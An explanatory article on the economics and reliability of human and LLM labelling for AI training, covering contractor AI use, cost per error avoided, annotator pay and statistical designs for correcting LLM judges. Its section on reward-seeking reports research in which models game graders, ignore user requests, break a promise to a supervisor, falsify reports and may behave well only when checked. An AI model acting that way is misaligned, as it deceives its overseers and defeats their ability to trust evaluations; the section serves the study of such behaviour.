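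A second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), covers a wider group of projects with more than 10,000 contractors. The rules forbid them to use AI for the work, but some do anyway, and companies have dismissed people for it. Other contractors look for signs of AI use, such as repeated words or suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable.

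If contractors copy a chatbot's verdicts, any filter that the developer tests against their labels will look more accurate than it is. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The articles rely on leaked documents and a few anonymous workers, so they show that these things happen but not how often.

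### Finding careless users

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to choose between. Companies have much less control over these users than over contractors, whom they can supervise. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify careless users without checking any individual choice.

The idea is to have two unequal models write the two answers. Attentive users will pick the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random will pick each model's about half the time. In the formula, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

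1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ (mu) is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer about 40 times in 50, and a careless one about 25 times.

Users' choices alone aren't enough to determine both η and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with a μ of 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. An algorithm then alternates between estimating how attentive each user is and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the estimates settle. The developer can then drop the choices of the least attentive users.

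The researchers tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model simulated attentive choices, and careless choices were random. The researchers trained a small Qwen model either on all the choices or only on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. The last column shows the results of filtering by users' true attentiveness, which a real developer would not know.

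| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Filtered | True attentiveness known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As the formula predicts, filtering helped when the models differed in quality and had no effect when they were equally good. If the difference is very large, the losing answers may be too weak for the model to learn much from them.

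The simulated users behaved just as the formula assumes, so the test does not show how well the method would work on real people. The method also assumes the same μ for everyone. Someone who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, might read carefully and still pick the stronger model only 55% of the time. If the developer assumes a μ of 0.8, the method will estimate that user's attentiveness at only about 0.17.

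The contractors in Cox's articles are useful test cases. Someone who always picks the worst answer would mostly choose the weaker model, so the method would rate them as inattentive and the filter would probably drop them. But someone who asks a good chatbot which answer is better would look very attentive.

The method also would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because the filter removes random errors and the error in the thumbs-up clicks was systematic. A user can read every word and still like flattery, and if the stronger model also flatters more, that user's choices will look especially reliable.

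### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Most of the problems described so far come from flaws in the feedback. A model may also learn that there is a grader and try to work out what the grader rewards. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a model in training was asked for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the request and answered 4.

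Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model optimizing for its grader's approval behaves the same as one optimizing for the task itself whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing the model's beliefs about a grader's preferences. They trained the model on synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks about those preferences.

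One test concerned two ways of writing the same step in Python, a loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension. One copy of the model learned from the documents that graders reward comprehensions while users or developers want loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants loops.

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored everyone's preferences would score about 0, and one that sided with the users or developers would score below 0. Giving the parties conflicting preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

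The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents set other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same thing happened with honesty. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version's honesty and a large effect on the late version's. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

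Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model showed a much smaller increase, which matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each had learned to cheat.

The o3 results come from one run of one model, before the safety training a released model would get, so they do not show how the public version behaves. They also do not explain the GPT-4o case, because a model can learn to flatter as a habit without representing who is rating it.

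The grader in the researchers' sample documents was a program, but the reasons for concern apply equally to human graders. Any grader makes some mistakes, and a reward-seeking model can get more reward by finding them. It may write faulty code that passes weak tests, or give human raters arguments that sound right to somebody in a hurry, like those that misled the evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues. Replacing people with programs, or the reverse, changes which mistakes the model can exploit.

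Even a perfect grader would not eliminate reward-seeking. A model might be honest only because it expects somebody to check, and behave differently where nobody does. It could also do well on safety tests for the same reason, so a good result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Punishing bad behaviour might just teach it more accurately what graders reward. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking in the versions saved during training as well as in the finished model.

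## What human and automated curation cost

A developer who knows how many errors each curator misses can calculate the cost of avoiding an error. In the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 question-and-answer pairs are wrong. The cheap automated filter keeps 30% of the wrong pairs, or 120, and the careful human rater keeps 10%, or 40. The study of German TikTok comments reports real prices of about $0.083 for a human label and $0.001 for a GPT-5.2 label.

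### The price of each error avoided

At those prices, 1,000 human checks cost $83 and 1,000 model checks cost $1. The human costs $82 more and lets through 80 fewer wrong pairs, so each error avoided costs about $1. In general, the price is

(cost of a human check − cost of a model check) / (p × (ψ of the filter − ψ of the human)),

where p is the generator's error rate and ψ is the share of wrong pairs that a curator keeps.

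Many generated texts take much longer to judge than short TikTok comments. An expert who earns $50 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each pair costs $12.50 per check. If the expert is as accurate as the rater in the example, each error avoided costs about $156. The last column of the table shows the costs for a better generator that gets 5% of its pairs wrong.

| Human curator | Cost of 1,000 checks | Price per error avoided (40% wrong) | Price per error avoided (5% wrong) |
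|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | $83 | $1 | $8 |
| Expert, 15 minutes per pair | $12,500 | $156 | $1,250 |

Human checking becomes worse value for money as generators improve, because people must read just as many pairs to find fewer errors. A more accurate expert would be better value. One who caught all 400 errors would find 120 that the filter missed, at about $104 each.

These prices cover only the checking, and someone also has to write the instructions or rubric. If that takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, it costs $2,000. This is 24 times the crowd workers' bill for 1,000 pairs, but spread over a million pairs it adds only a fifth of a cent per pair. Human raters and LLM judges both need instructions, so writing them raises the total cost of either method more than it changes the difference between the two.

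Supervision makes human curation more expensive. If a second expert rechecks every tenth pair, the cost per error avoided rises from $156 to about $172. The calculation leaves out delay, but one expert working full time would need more than six weeks to complete 1,000 checks of 15 minutes each.

The automated filter has hidden costs too. The $1 is what a customer pays for the computing, which may be less than it costs to provide. The $1 also leaves out testing how well the filter works. Measuring its keep rates by paying the same expert to check 200 pairs would cost $2,500.

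Finally, the human and the filter both discard correct pairs. The human drops 30 and the filter drops 60. The 30 extra pairs the human keeps are worth almost nothing if the generator can replace them for a fraction of a cent. If each were worth $1, they would lower the human's net extra cost from $82 to $52, or 65 cents per error avoided.

### Prices measured in studies

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) is one of the few studies that report what happened to the labels they paid for. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant several people, an unspecified person or one particular person. Local linguistics students and crowd workers each labelled 48 comments, and more than 40 LLM configurations labelled the full set of 174.

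The crowd workers who said they had expertise in English cost $40.98 per 100 examples, which is the total bill divided by all their labels. Hartmann disregarded 23 of these 41 workers, mainly because of inattention and low accuracy, but still had to pay them. Dividing the same bill by only the labels of the remaining 18 workers gives $93.33 per 100.

| Labels | Price of one human label | Price of one model label |
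|---|---|---|
| Preference labels, Lee and colleagues (2023) | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Preference labels, Skywork (2025) | $0.10–0.70 | – |
| TikTok comments, Hakimi and colleagues (2026) | $0.08 | $0.001 |
| Pronouns, crowd workers, all labels (Hartmann) | $0.41 | – |
| Pronouns, crowd workers, usable labels only | $0.93 | – |
| Pronouns, local students | $0.69 | – |

A human label cost about 11 times as much as a model label in the 2023 comparison and about 80 times as much in the TikTok study. The texts differed in length, and the 2023 figures were estimates from price lists, so the ratios are only a rough guide to how the gap has changed.

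Hartmann concludes that the students were cheaper per usable example, at $68.75 per 100, but the comparison counts the cost of rejected people as waste only for the crowd workers. The selection removed people who scored below chance on comments that needed outside context, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Some of the 23 workers may therefore have been attentive but average. The same selection kept just two of the seven students. If the cost of the other five also counted as waste, the students would cost about $241 per 100 usable examples, and the crowd workers would be much cheaper.

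The paper also prices 100 correct labels at $59.82 for the crowd workers and $85.13 for the students. The crowd workers' figure again uses the nominal price, so it applies only to a developer who keeps every worker's labels, 31.5% of which were wrong. A developer who kept only the 18 selected workers would pay about $119 per 100 correct labels, assuming they matched the selected group's average accuracy of 78.5%.

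The best LLM, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. One student reached 95.7%, and a majority vote of the students and the crowd workers with claimed expertise reached 86.2%. Hartmann declines to put a price on the LLM labels, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a loss and that prices leave out environmental costs. But the paper cites a linguistics project by Morin and Marttinen Larsson that used GPT-5 to annotate over 140,000 lines of text for $104 in fees, or less than a tenth of a cent per line.

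The price per correct label leaves out the value of participants' mistakes in this study. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural. Many participants treated it as generic, which followed more naturally from the definitions, while the LLMs tended to apply the instructions as written. The participants' comments exposed the inconsistency, and Hartmann revised the categories.

### What AI companies spend

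The sums are much larger at the leading AI companies. Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing for leading models in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenues of the main labelling vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported costs of training models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

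The two totals cover different things, so the ratio of 3.1 does not measure how any one company divides its budget. A vendor's revenue includes profit and work for every customer, even work that did not go into any of these models. The computing total includes only the final training runs, not earlier experiments or the cost of building data centres. Both choices raise the ratio, while leaving out people whom AI companies employ directly lowers it.

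Zhu and Kang also estimate that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, which they attribute largely to Mercor. That is hard to believe for the market as a whole. Scale's revenue was $870 million in 2024, and Forbes puts the company's revenue over its entire history at $2.5 billion, which leaves up to about $600 million for the years before 2024. Mercor was still small. Sacra, a research firm, puts its annualized revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024. (Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

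Two estimates in the same post assume a price of $100 per human-made example. At that price, the 140,000 examples used for reinforcement learning in MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, would have cost $14 million, 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing. MiniMax did not publish what its data cost, and examples taken from another model would have been far cheaper. Zhu and Kang write that even at $10 per example, the data would have cost almost three times as much as the computing.

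Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein). About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to a post by co-founder Brendan Foody cited in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion at the end of October.

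*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the same documents, says that roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. About $67 of every $100 an AI company spends on Mercor's services therefore pays for people's work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which is about $133 each.

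Scale AI has grown much more slowly. Zhu and Kang quote a forecast that its revenue would reach $2 billion in 2025, but Forbes reports that it was just under $1 billion. Not all of that came from labelling, because Scale shifted its investment towards AI applications for businesses and governments. Scale nevertheless says its data business grew strongly in 2025 and is now profitable.

Using outside vendors also creates a security risk. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack in March 2026. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, describes Meta as a client Mercor lost because of the breach, and the relationship had not resumed by late July.

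### Why automation increased spending on people

Spending on human work rose while LLM judges and exact checks spread. One explanation is that people increasingly write the standards that automated graders apply. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers in the industry. It reports that AI companies worried that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work in detail.

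An expert-written rubric can be used many times. Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and takes four hours to write a legal task and its rubric. An LLM judge then uses the rubric to grade 1,000 attempts at $0.001 each. The total is $401, or about 40 cents per attempt, and $400 of it goes to the lawyer. If the lawyer instead spent 15 minutes reading each attempt, grading would cost $25 per attempt, about 60 times as much.

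Foody makes a similar argument in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. He says Mercor can pay some poets $150 an hour because a model that learns from them once can use the skill with billions of users. He compares their work to an English professor writing a rubric for grading essays. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this kind of work to designing the bar exam.

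A rubric also stops being useful once models can do the task. Some AI companies want rubrics only for problems their models still get wrong, so workers have to find requests the model fails at, known as "stumpers". As models improve, stumpers take longer to find. One retail specialist in Dzieza's feature, who was trying to stump models by asking for inventory dashboards, said the work was much harder than it sounds.

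A single task can involve several people. One person writes the rubric and another grades it. A third may write an ideal answer, and a fourth may explain each step towards it in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Mercor also has teams act out work at invented companies. A team might produce a hundred or more emails, meeting notes and forecasts for a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses those files to write tasks that the model fails, along with new rubrics and ideal answers.

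An error in a rubric can affect many grades because the judge repeats it. If the lawyer's rubric rewards citing a repealed law, all 1,000 grades may be affected, while a human rater who misjudges one attempt affects only that grade. AI companies therefore have a reason to pay for expertise and for a second person to check the rubric.

The demand may change. According to 茄子's report, some researchers think simulated software, where models practise a task and are tested on whether they succeed, could replace human feedback in some cases. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds such software, in July 2026. Mercor also expects less than a third of its revenue to come from makers of foundation models by 2030, as other businesses buy tests and training for their own models.

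In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) predicts that demand for specialized knowledge will keep growing as models improve, though his company, Mercor, sells that knowledge. He also says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. That comparison seems to leave out contractors, so it doesn't show that Mercor spends more on AI than on human work.

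### Pay, waiting and cancelled projects

Pay varies widely. In late 2025, Mercor advertised work at $20 to $185 an hour, and Surge offered up to $1,000 for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. A journalist interviewed by Nieman Lab earned about $35 an hour on the platform Outlier. Some contractors are very satisfied with the pay, including one who told Advisor Perspectives that they would never earn as much again.

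The top rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 longer interviews, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which together come to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

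Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours effectively earns about $11.76 an hour.

The survey also casts doubt on the quality of some human labels. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated time felt that it was often too short for accurate work. About 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. A trade union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and its 160 respondents may not be typical of the workforce. But their complaints fit the experiments in which people made more mistakes when they were short of time or tools.

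Dzieza's interviews suggest that better-paid workers face some of the same problems. A woman he calls Katya had lost work in content marketing to AI before Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. On a later project, she had to do harder work in the same time for $8 an hour less.

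Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. Managers replaced people who couldn't keep up. A television writer called Chris was so worried about this that he turned off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and finished tasks without pay when he went over the limit. Unreported work harms the worker and makes the recorded labour too low. If an expert reports three hours for a task that took four, the task took a third more labour than the records show.

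The software, called Insightful, records what workers do on their computers, and the company may deduct time that it classifies as unproductive. The companies say they need it to record hours accurately and to stop people from cheating by using AI. Workers also have little information to bargain with. They usually don't know which AI company the work is for, and if they find out, their contracts forbid them from telling even colleagues.

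People take the work for the money and because other jobs are scarce. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people who already have full-time jobs. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a freelance journalist in India whose regular assignments did not cover her bills. In the union's survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

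### Contractors who use AI

Some workers hand part of the job to a chatbot. The retail specialist in Dzieza's feature had eight hours for each stumper until managers cut the limit to five, then three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompts so that they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, had it make the text sound more human.

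Cox's September 2026 article about dismissals from OpenAI projects quotes one contractor who said people used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the surest way to lose the job quickly. Another shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. That contractor had found no joy in the work and said they had "just needed a little boost".

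The ban also covers reviewers who check other contractors' work. They may not use AI translation or the writing assistant Grammarly, even to write comments. Under the instructions, reviewers who suspect AI use should consider the overall pattern and not reveal what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide it. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

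The practice makes it hard for a developer to know what it is buying. If the careful human rater in the opening example secretly copies the cheap filter's verdict on a quarter of the pairs, the rater keeps about 60 wrong pairs instead of 40. The developer pays the same bill but avoids only 60 errors instead of 80, so each avoided error costs $1.37 instead of about $1. If the expert does the same, the cost per avoided error rises from $156 to $208.

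Copied labels also inflate a filter's measured agreement with people. If the true figure is 80% and a fifth of the supposedly human labels come from the same model as the filter, the measured figure will be 84%. A developer might then replace people with the filter because of the inflated figure.

Rubrics have the same problem. If a contractor gets a rubric from ChatGPT and an LLM judge applies it, the developer has paid for a human expert but received almost entirely automated feedback. Any bias the two models share will go unchallenged, because the contractor did not supply the independent standard they were hired to provide.

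AI assistance can make human labels more useful, as it did in the Skywork project. But the Skywork team knew which tools its annotators had and could measure the effect. When contractors hide their use of AI, the developer can't tell whether they checked the chatbot's answer or copied it.

The number of dismissals is a poor guide to how many contractors use chatbots, because it counts only the people reviewers caught. Managers on some projects remove people for being slow, but reviewers treat very fast work as suspicious. An honest contractor who learns to work quickly may therefore attract suspicion, while one who uses a chatbot can avoid it by waiting before submitting.

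## Sampling methods that divide the work between people and models

A developer can have a model judge every generated text and pay people to judge only a random sample. The developer then uses the average difference between the model's verdicts and people's verdicts on the sample to correct the result for the whole dataset. Statisticians call this a two-stage design. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends it over the common practice of comparing an LLM judge with a few human labels, discarding those labels and then relying on the judge alone.

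### Correcting a judge's verdicts

If the model scores all N texts and people score n of them, the estimated average human score is

average model score on all N texts + average of (human score − model score) on the n texts.

In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 question-and-answer pairs are correct. The cheap filter passes 540 correct pairs and 120 wrong ones, so using it alone would give an estimate of 66% correct. The developer has people check 100 random pairs. By chance, this sample is better than the rest, and people approve 64 of the pairs while the filter passes 72. The filter overestimated the sample's share of correct pairs by 8 points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 66 − 8 = 58%. The human labels alone would have given 64%, which is further from the true 60%. The filter helped because it passed 72% of the sample but only 66% of the full set, which indicated that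 the sample was unusually good.

The judge doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Because the sample is random, its average difference is an unbiased estimate of the average difference across the full dataset, and an inaccurate judge only makes the result less precise. An audit that starts with suspicious items, like the one Tang and colleagues ran, may find more errors but can't be used for this estimate.

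The method treats human labels as the truth, and Kim notes that it has no remedy for unreliable raters. Raters who secretly copy the model are a particular problem, because there is no difference to correct where labels are copied. The filter is 6 points too generous across all 1,000 pairs, but if contractors copied its verdict on a quarter of the sample, the measured difference would average only 4.5 points.

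### What the model's judgements are worth

The gain in precision depends on R², the squared correlation between the model's scores and people's. R² is the share of the variance in human scores that the model's scores predict. If human scores have variance σ², the predicted part has variance R²σ² and the rest has variance (1 − R²)σ².

With plentiful model judgements, the developer knows the average of the predicted part almost exactly. Only the average of the leftover part is uncertain, and n human labels estimate it with a variance of

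(1 − R²)σ²/n.

A study that used human labels alone, and had n_eff of them, would have a variance of σ²/n_eff. The two studies are equally precise when

n_eff = n/(1 − R²).

So 200 human labels at an R² of 0.4 are worth 200/0.6, or about 333.

To get the full gain, the developer must weight the model's scores correctly. The simple correction gives them full weight, which is too much for a noisy judge. The best weight for the cheap filter is about 0.64. The filter's pass rate was 6 points higher on the sample than on the whole dataset, so with this weight the developer would lower the human figure of 64% by about 4 points instead of 6, to roughly 60%.

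Model judgements are not always plentiful. With N of them, the predicted part adds R²σ²/N to the variance, and the effective number becomes

n_eff = n/(1 − R²(1 − n/N)).

| R² | Value of 200 human labels, unlimited model judgements | Value of 200 human labels, 1,000 texts judged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 238 |
| 0.4 | 333 | 294 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 385 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 556 |

This explains a rule of thumb in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces evalstats, a free toolkit for making such corrections. The paper advises developers to aim for an R² of at least 0.4, where human labels count for about 1.5 times their number. The simple formula gives 1.67 times, but Arawjo's simulations used 1,000 judged items, and 200 human labels among 1,000 items count for 1.47 times their number. The simulated gain at an R² of 0.4 averaged 1.57 times,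 with a lower bound of 1.36. The second formula gives 1.57 times for about 90 human labels. Arawjo considers a judge not worth using if its R² is below about 0.2.

A developer can also work backwards from the precision needed. In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 human labels and R² is 0.7. It can reach that precision with 65 human labels if the model judges 2,000 items, or with 100 human labels if the model judges 400. However many items the model judges, the study needs at least 60 human labels, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high leads to too few human labels, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low figure. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison, and tuning the judge on separate data so that its errors on the sample are typical.

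### A judge that added little

For yes-or-no verdicts, R² follows from the generator's error rate p and the filter's keep rates φ and ψ:

R² = p(1 − p)(φ − ψ)²/(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all examples that the filter keeps. For the cheap filter (φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3), R² is 0.39 when 40% of the pairs are wrong. If a better generator gets only 5% wrong, the same filter has an R² of 0.15. Its verdicts then stretch the human labels much less, because most of what it rejects is correct.

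Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, report a real case in which a weak judge added little to human labels. They studied systems that look up documents before answering a question. A system behaved properly if it answered correctly when the search had found what it needed, and said "I don't know" when the search had failed. For one system, 200 human-labelled examples gave a 95% interval 0.094 wide for how often it behaved properly. Adding 5,000 examples judged by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, narrowed the interval only to 0.080, and the average error of the estimate hardly changed.

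An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so about 75 more human labels would have narrowed it by the same amount. This narrowing corresponds to an R² of just under 0.3.

The judge's main fault was leniency. It accepted 88% of correct answers but also 43% of wrong ones, and it reported a successful search in 19% of the cases where the search had failed. Its verdicts alone would have implied that 57% of answers were correct, when the true figure was about 30%. The acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers give an R² of about 0.17 for answer correctness. By the formula, 5,000 judgements should then narrow the interval for correctness from 0.125 to 0.114, and the actual result was 0.115. Even unlimited judgements of this quality would make 200 human labels only as informative as about 240 labels alone, so a better judge would have helped far more than extra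 verdicts from this one.

### Choosing what people check

The sample that people review has to be random, but different kinds of items can be sampled at different rates. Human review is more useful where the model's verdicts predict people's verdicts poorly, and the accuracy of those predictions can vary widely. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects.

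If human scores vary equally in each group of texts, the plan that needs the fewest human checks for a given precision samples each group at a rate proportional to √(1 − R²). Kim works through an example with two groups of 500 texts, where R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the target precision equals that of 200 human labels. Under this plan, people check 33 texts from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. Checking 150 from the first and 45 from the second is just as precise but takes 195 checks.

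Checking both groups at the same rate would take about 101 checks, only seven more than careful allocation. The largest saving Kim found was 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. A developer without good pilot data therefore loses little by sampling both groups at the same rate, whereas concentrating on the wrong group can double the number of checks needed.

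Labels from uneven samples also need weights. If people check one text in 15 from one group and one in 8 from another, each label has to count for 15 texts in the first group and 8 in the second. The developer must therefore know each text's chance of selection, which must be greater than zero.

People can also check just one part of an item. For each answer, von Däniken and colleagues could collect a label for whether the search had succeeded, a label for whether the answer was correct, or both. Search labels were more useful for estimating how often a system behaved properly. If the search failed, the system should have declined to answer, and a program can detect whether it did. If the search succeeded and the system declined anyway, it behaved wrongly. A person needs to check the answer only when the search succeeded and the system answered. For a system built on Qwen3.5, search labels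 alone provided 66% of the information in a pair of labels, and answer labels alone provided 29%. Answer labels were more useful for estimating how often answers were correct.

### Full labels or comparisons

A person can supply the right label for a text or just say which of two model-made labels is closer to it. The comparison is usually quicker. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, worked out how to split a fixed budget between the two. If a comparison costs 1 and a full label costs c, the constraint is

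c × full labels + comparisons ≤ budget.

With a budget of 1,000 and a c of 5, a developer could buy 200 full labels, or 100 full labels and 500 comparisons.

Comparisons alone are not enough, because they can't reveal an error that both models share. Suppose two models rate a message's politeness at 4 and 5, and the right score is 3. A person will say that 4 is closer, but would say the same if the right score were 2 or 1, so more comparisons would not show how far off the models are. Dong and colleagues proved that, in general, without a meaningful share of full labels the estimate does not converge on the right value, however much data the developer collects. Comparisons are optional and worth buying only if the information they add justifies their price.

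The method starts with a small set of fully labelled examples and uses them to predict how much a full label or a comparison for each new item would improve the final estimate. It then assigns each item at random to a full label, a comparison or neither, with probabilities that fit the budget. Every item has at least a small chance of a full label.

The researchers tested this on the link between hedging (phrases such as "I think") and politeness in online requests, with GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model supplying the cheap scores. The method was more precise than simpler ways of spending the same budget. However, the researchers derived the comparisons from existing human scores instead of asking people for new ones, so every comparison was consistent with the full label. Real preference labels contain mistakes, which would make them less useful.

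### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Some developers want to know whether they can stop paying annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person and the model on how well each matches the remaining annotators. The model wins if

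share of items where the model does at least as well > share where the annotator does at least as well − ε,

and the result is statistically significant. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. A model passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the model does at least as well as one annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 90%, with ties counting for both. The model can still win if the allowance, ε, is 0.2, but not if it is 0.1. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, since experts cost the most. The model therefore gets the largest allowance on expert work, where mistakes may do the most harm, so a developer working on medical data may want a smaller one.

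They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With plain instructions, no model passed on either of the two datasets closest to curation, which involved rating model-written summaries and comparing chatbot conversations. Two models passed on the summaries when the prompt included four worked examples.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which rarely happens in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether disagreement among the three rises. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for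 each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 of 20 datasets. About 100 items were often enough for a clear result.

Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness. A pass also means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only at 0.2 or above. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below 0.2, so for much of the preference data used in RLHF, the test can't show whether a model is a good substitute for people.

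Calderon and colleagues consider a pass sufficient reason to rely on the model's labels. Arawjo is stricter and advises correcting a judge's scores with human labels however well the two agree. In a constructed example, an LLM judge scores feedback, written in two styles, on 60 practice job interviews. The plainer style is truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the plainer feedback is shorter. The judge's scores agree well with human labels (0.83, where 1 is perfect) but show no difference between the styles. Correcting them with 15 human labels per style gives the plainer style an advantage of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

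Arawjo's position seems safer for measuring quality, because a replacement test compares the model with one typical annotator, but the model's tendencies will affect every label.

### Sending difficult items to people

In routing, people decide the items that a program predicts the models will get wrong, rather than checking a random sample. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Wayfair, an online furniture shop. The task is to decide whether a picture can be the main image for a product, given the picture, the listing and 11 rules. A small program estimates the chance that a cheap model will be right without reasoning first, the chance that it will be right with reasoning, and the chance that both attempts will fail. The program then assigns the item to the model without reasoning, the model with reasoning, or a human reviewer.

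| Method | Accuracy | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68.0% | – |
| Reasoning model only | 69.3% | – |
| Router | 82.8% | 21.7% |
| Simple rule based on the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% |

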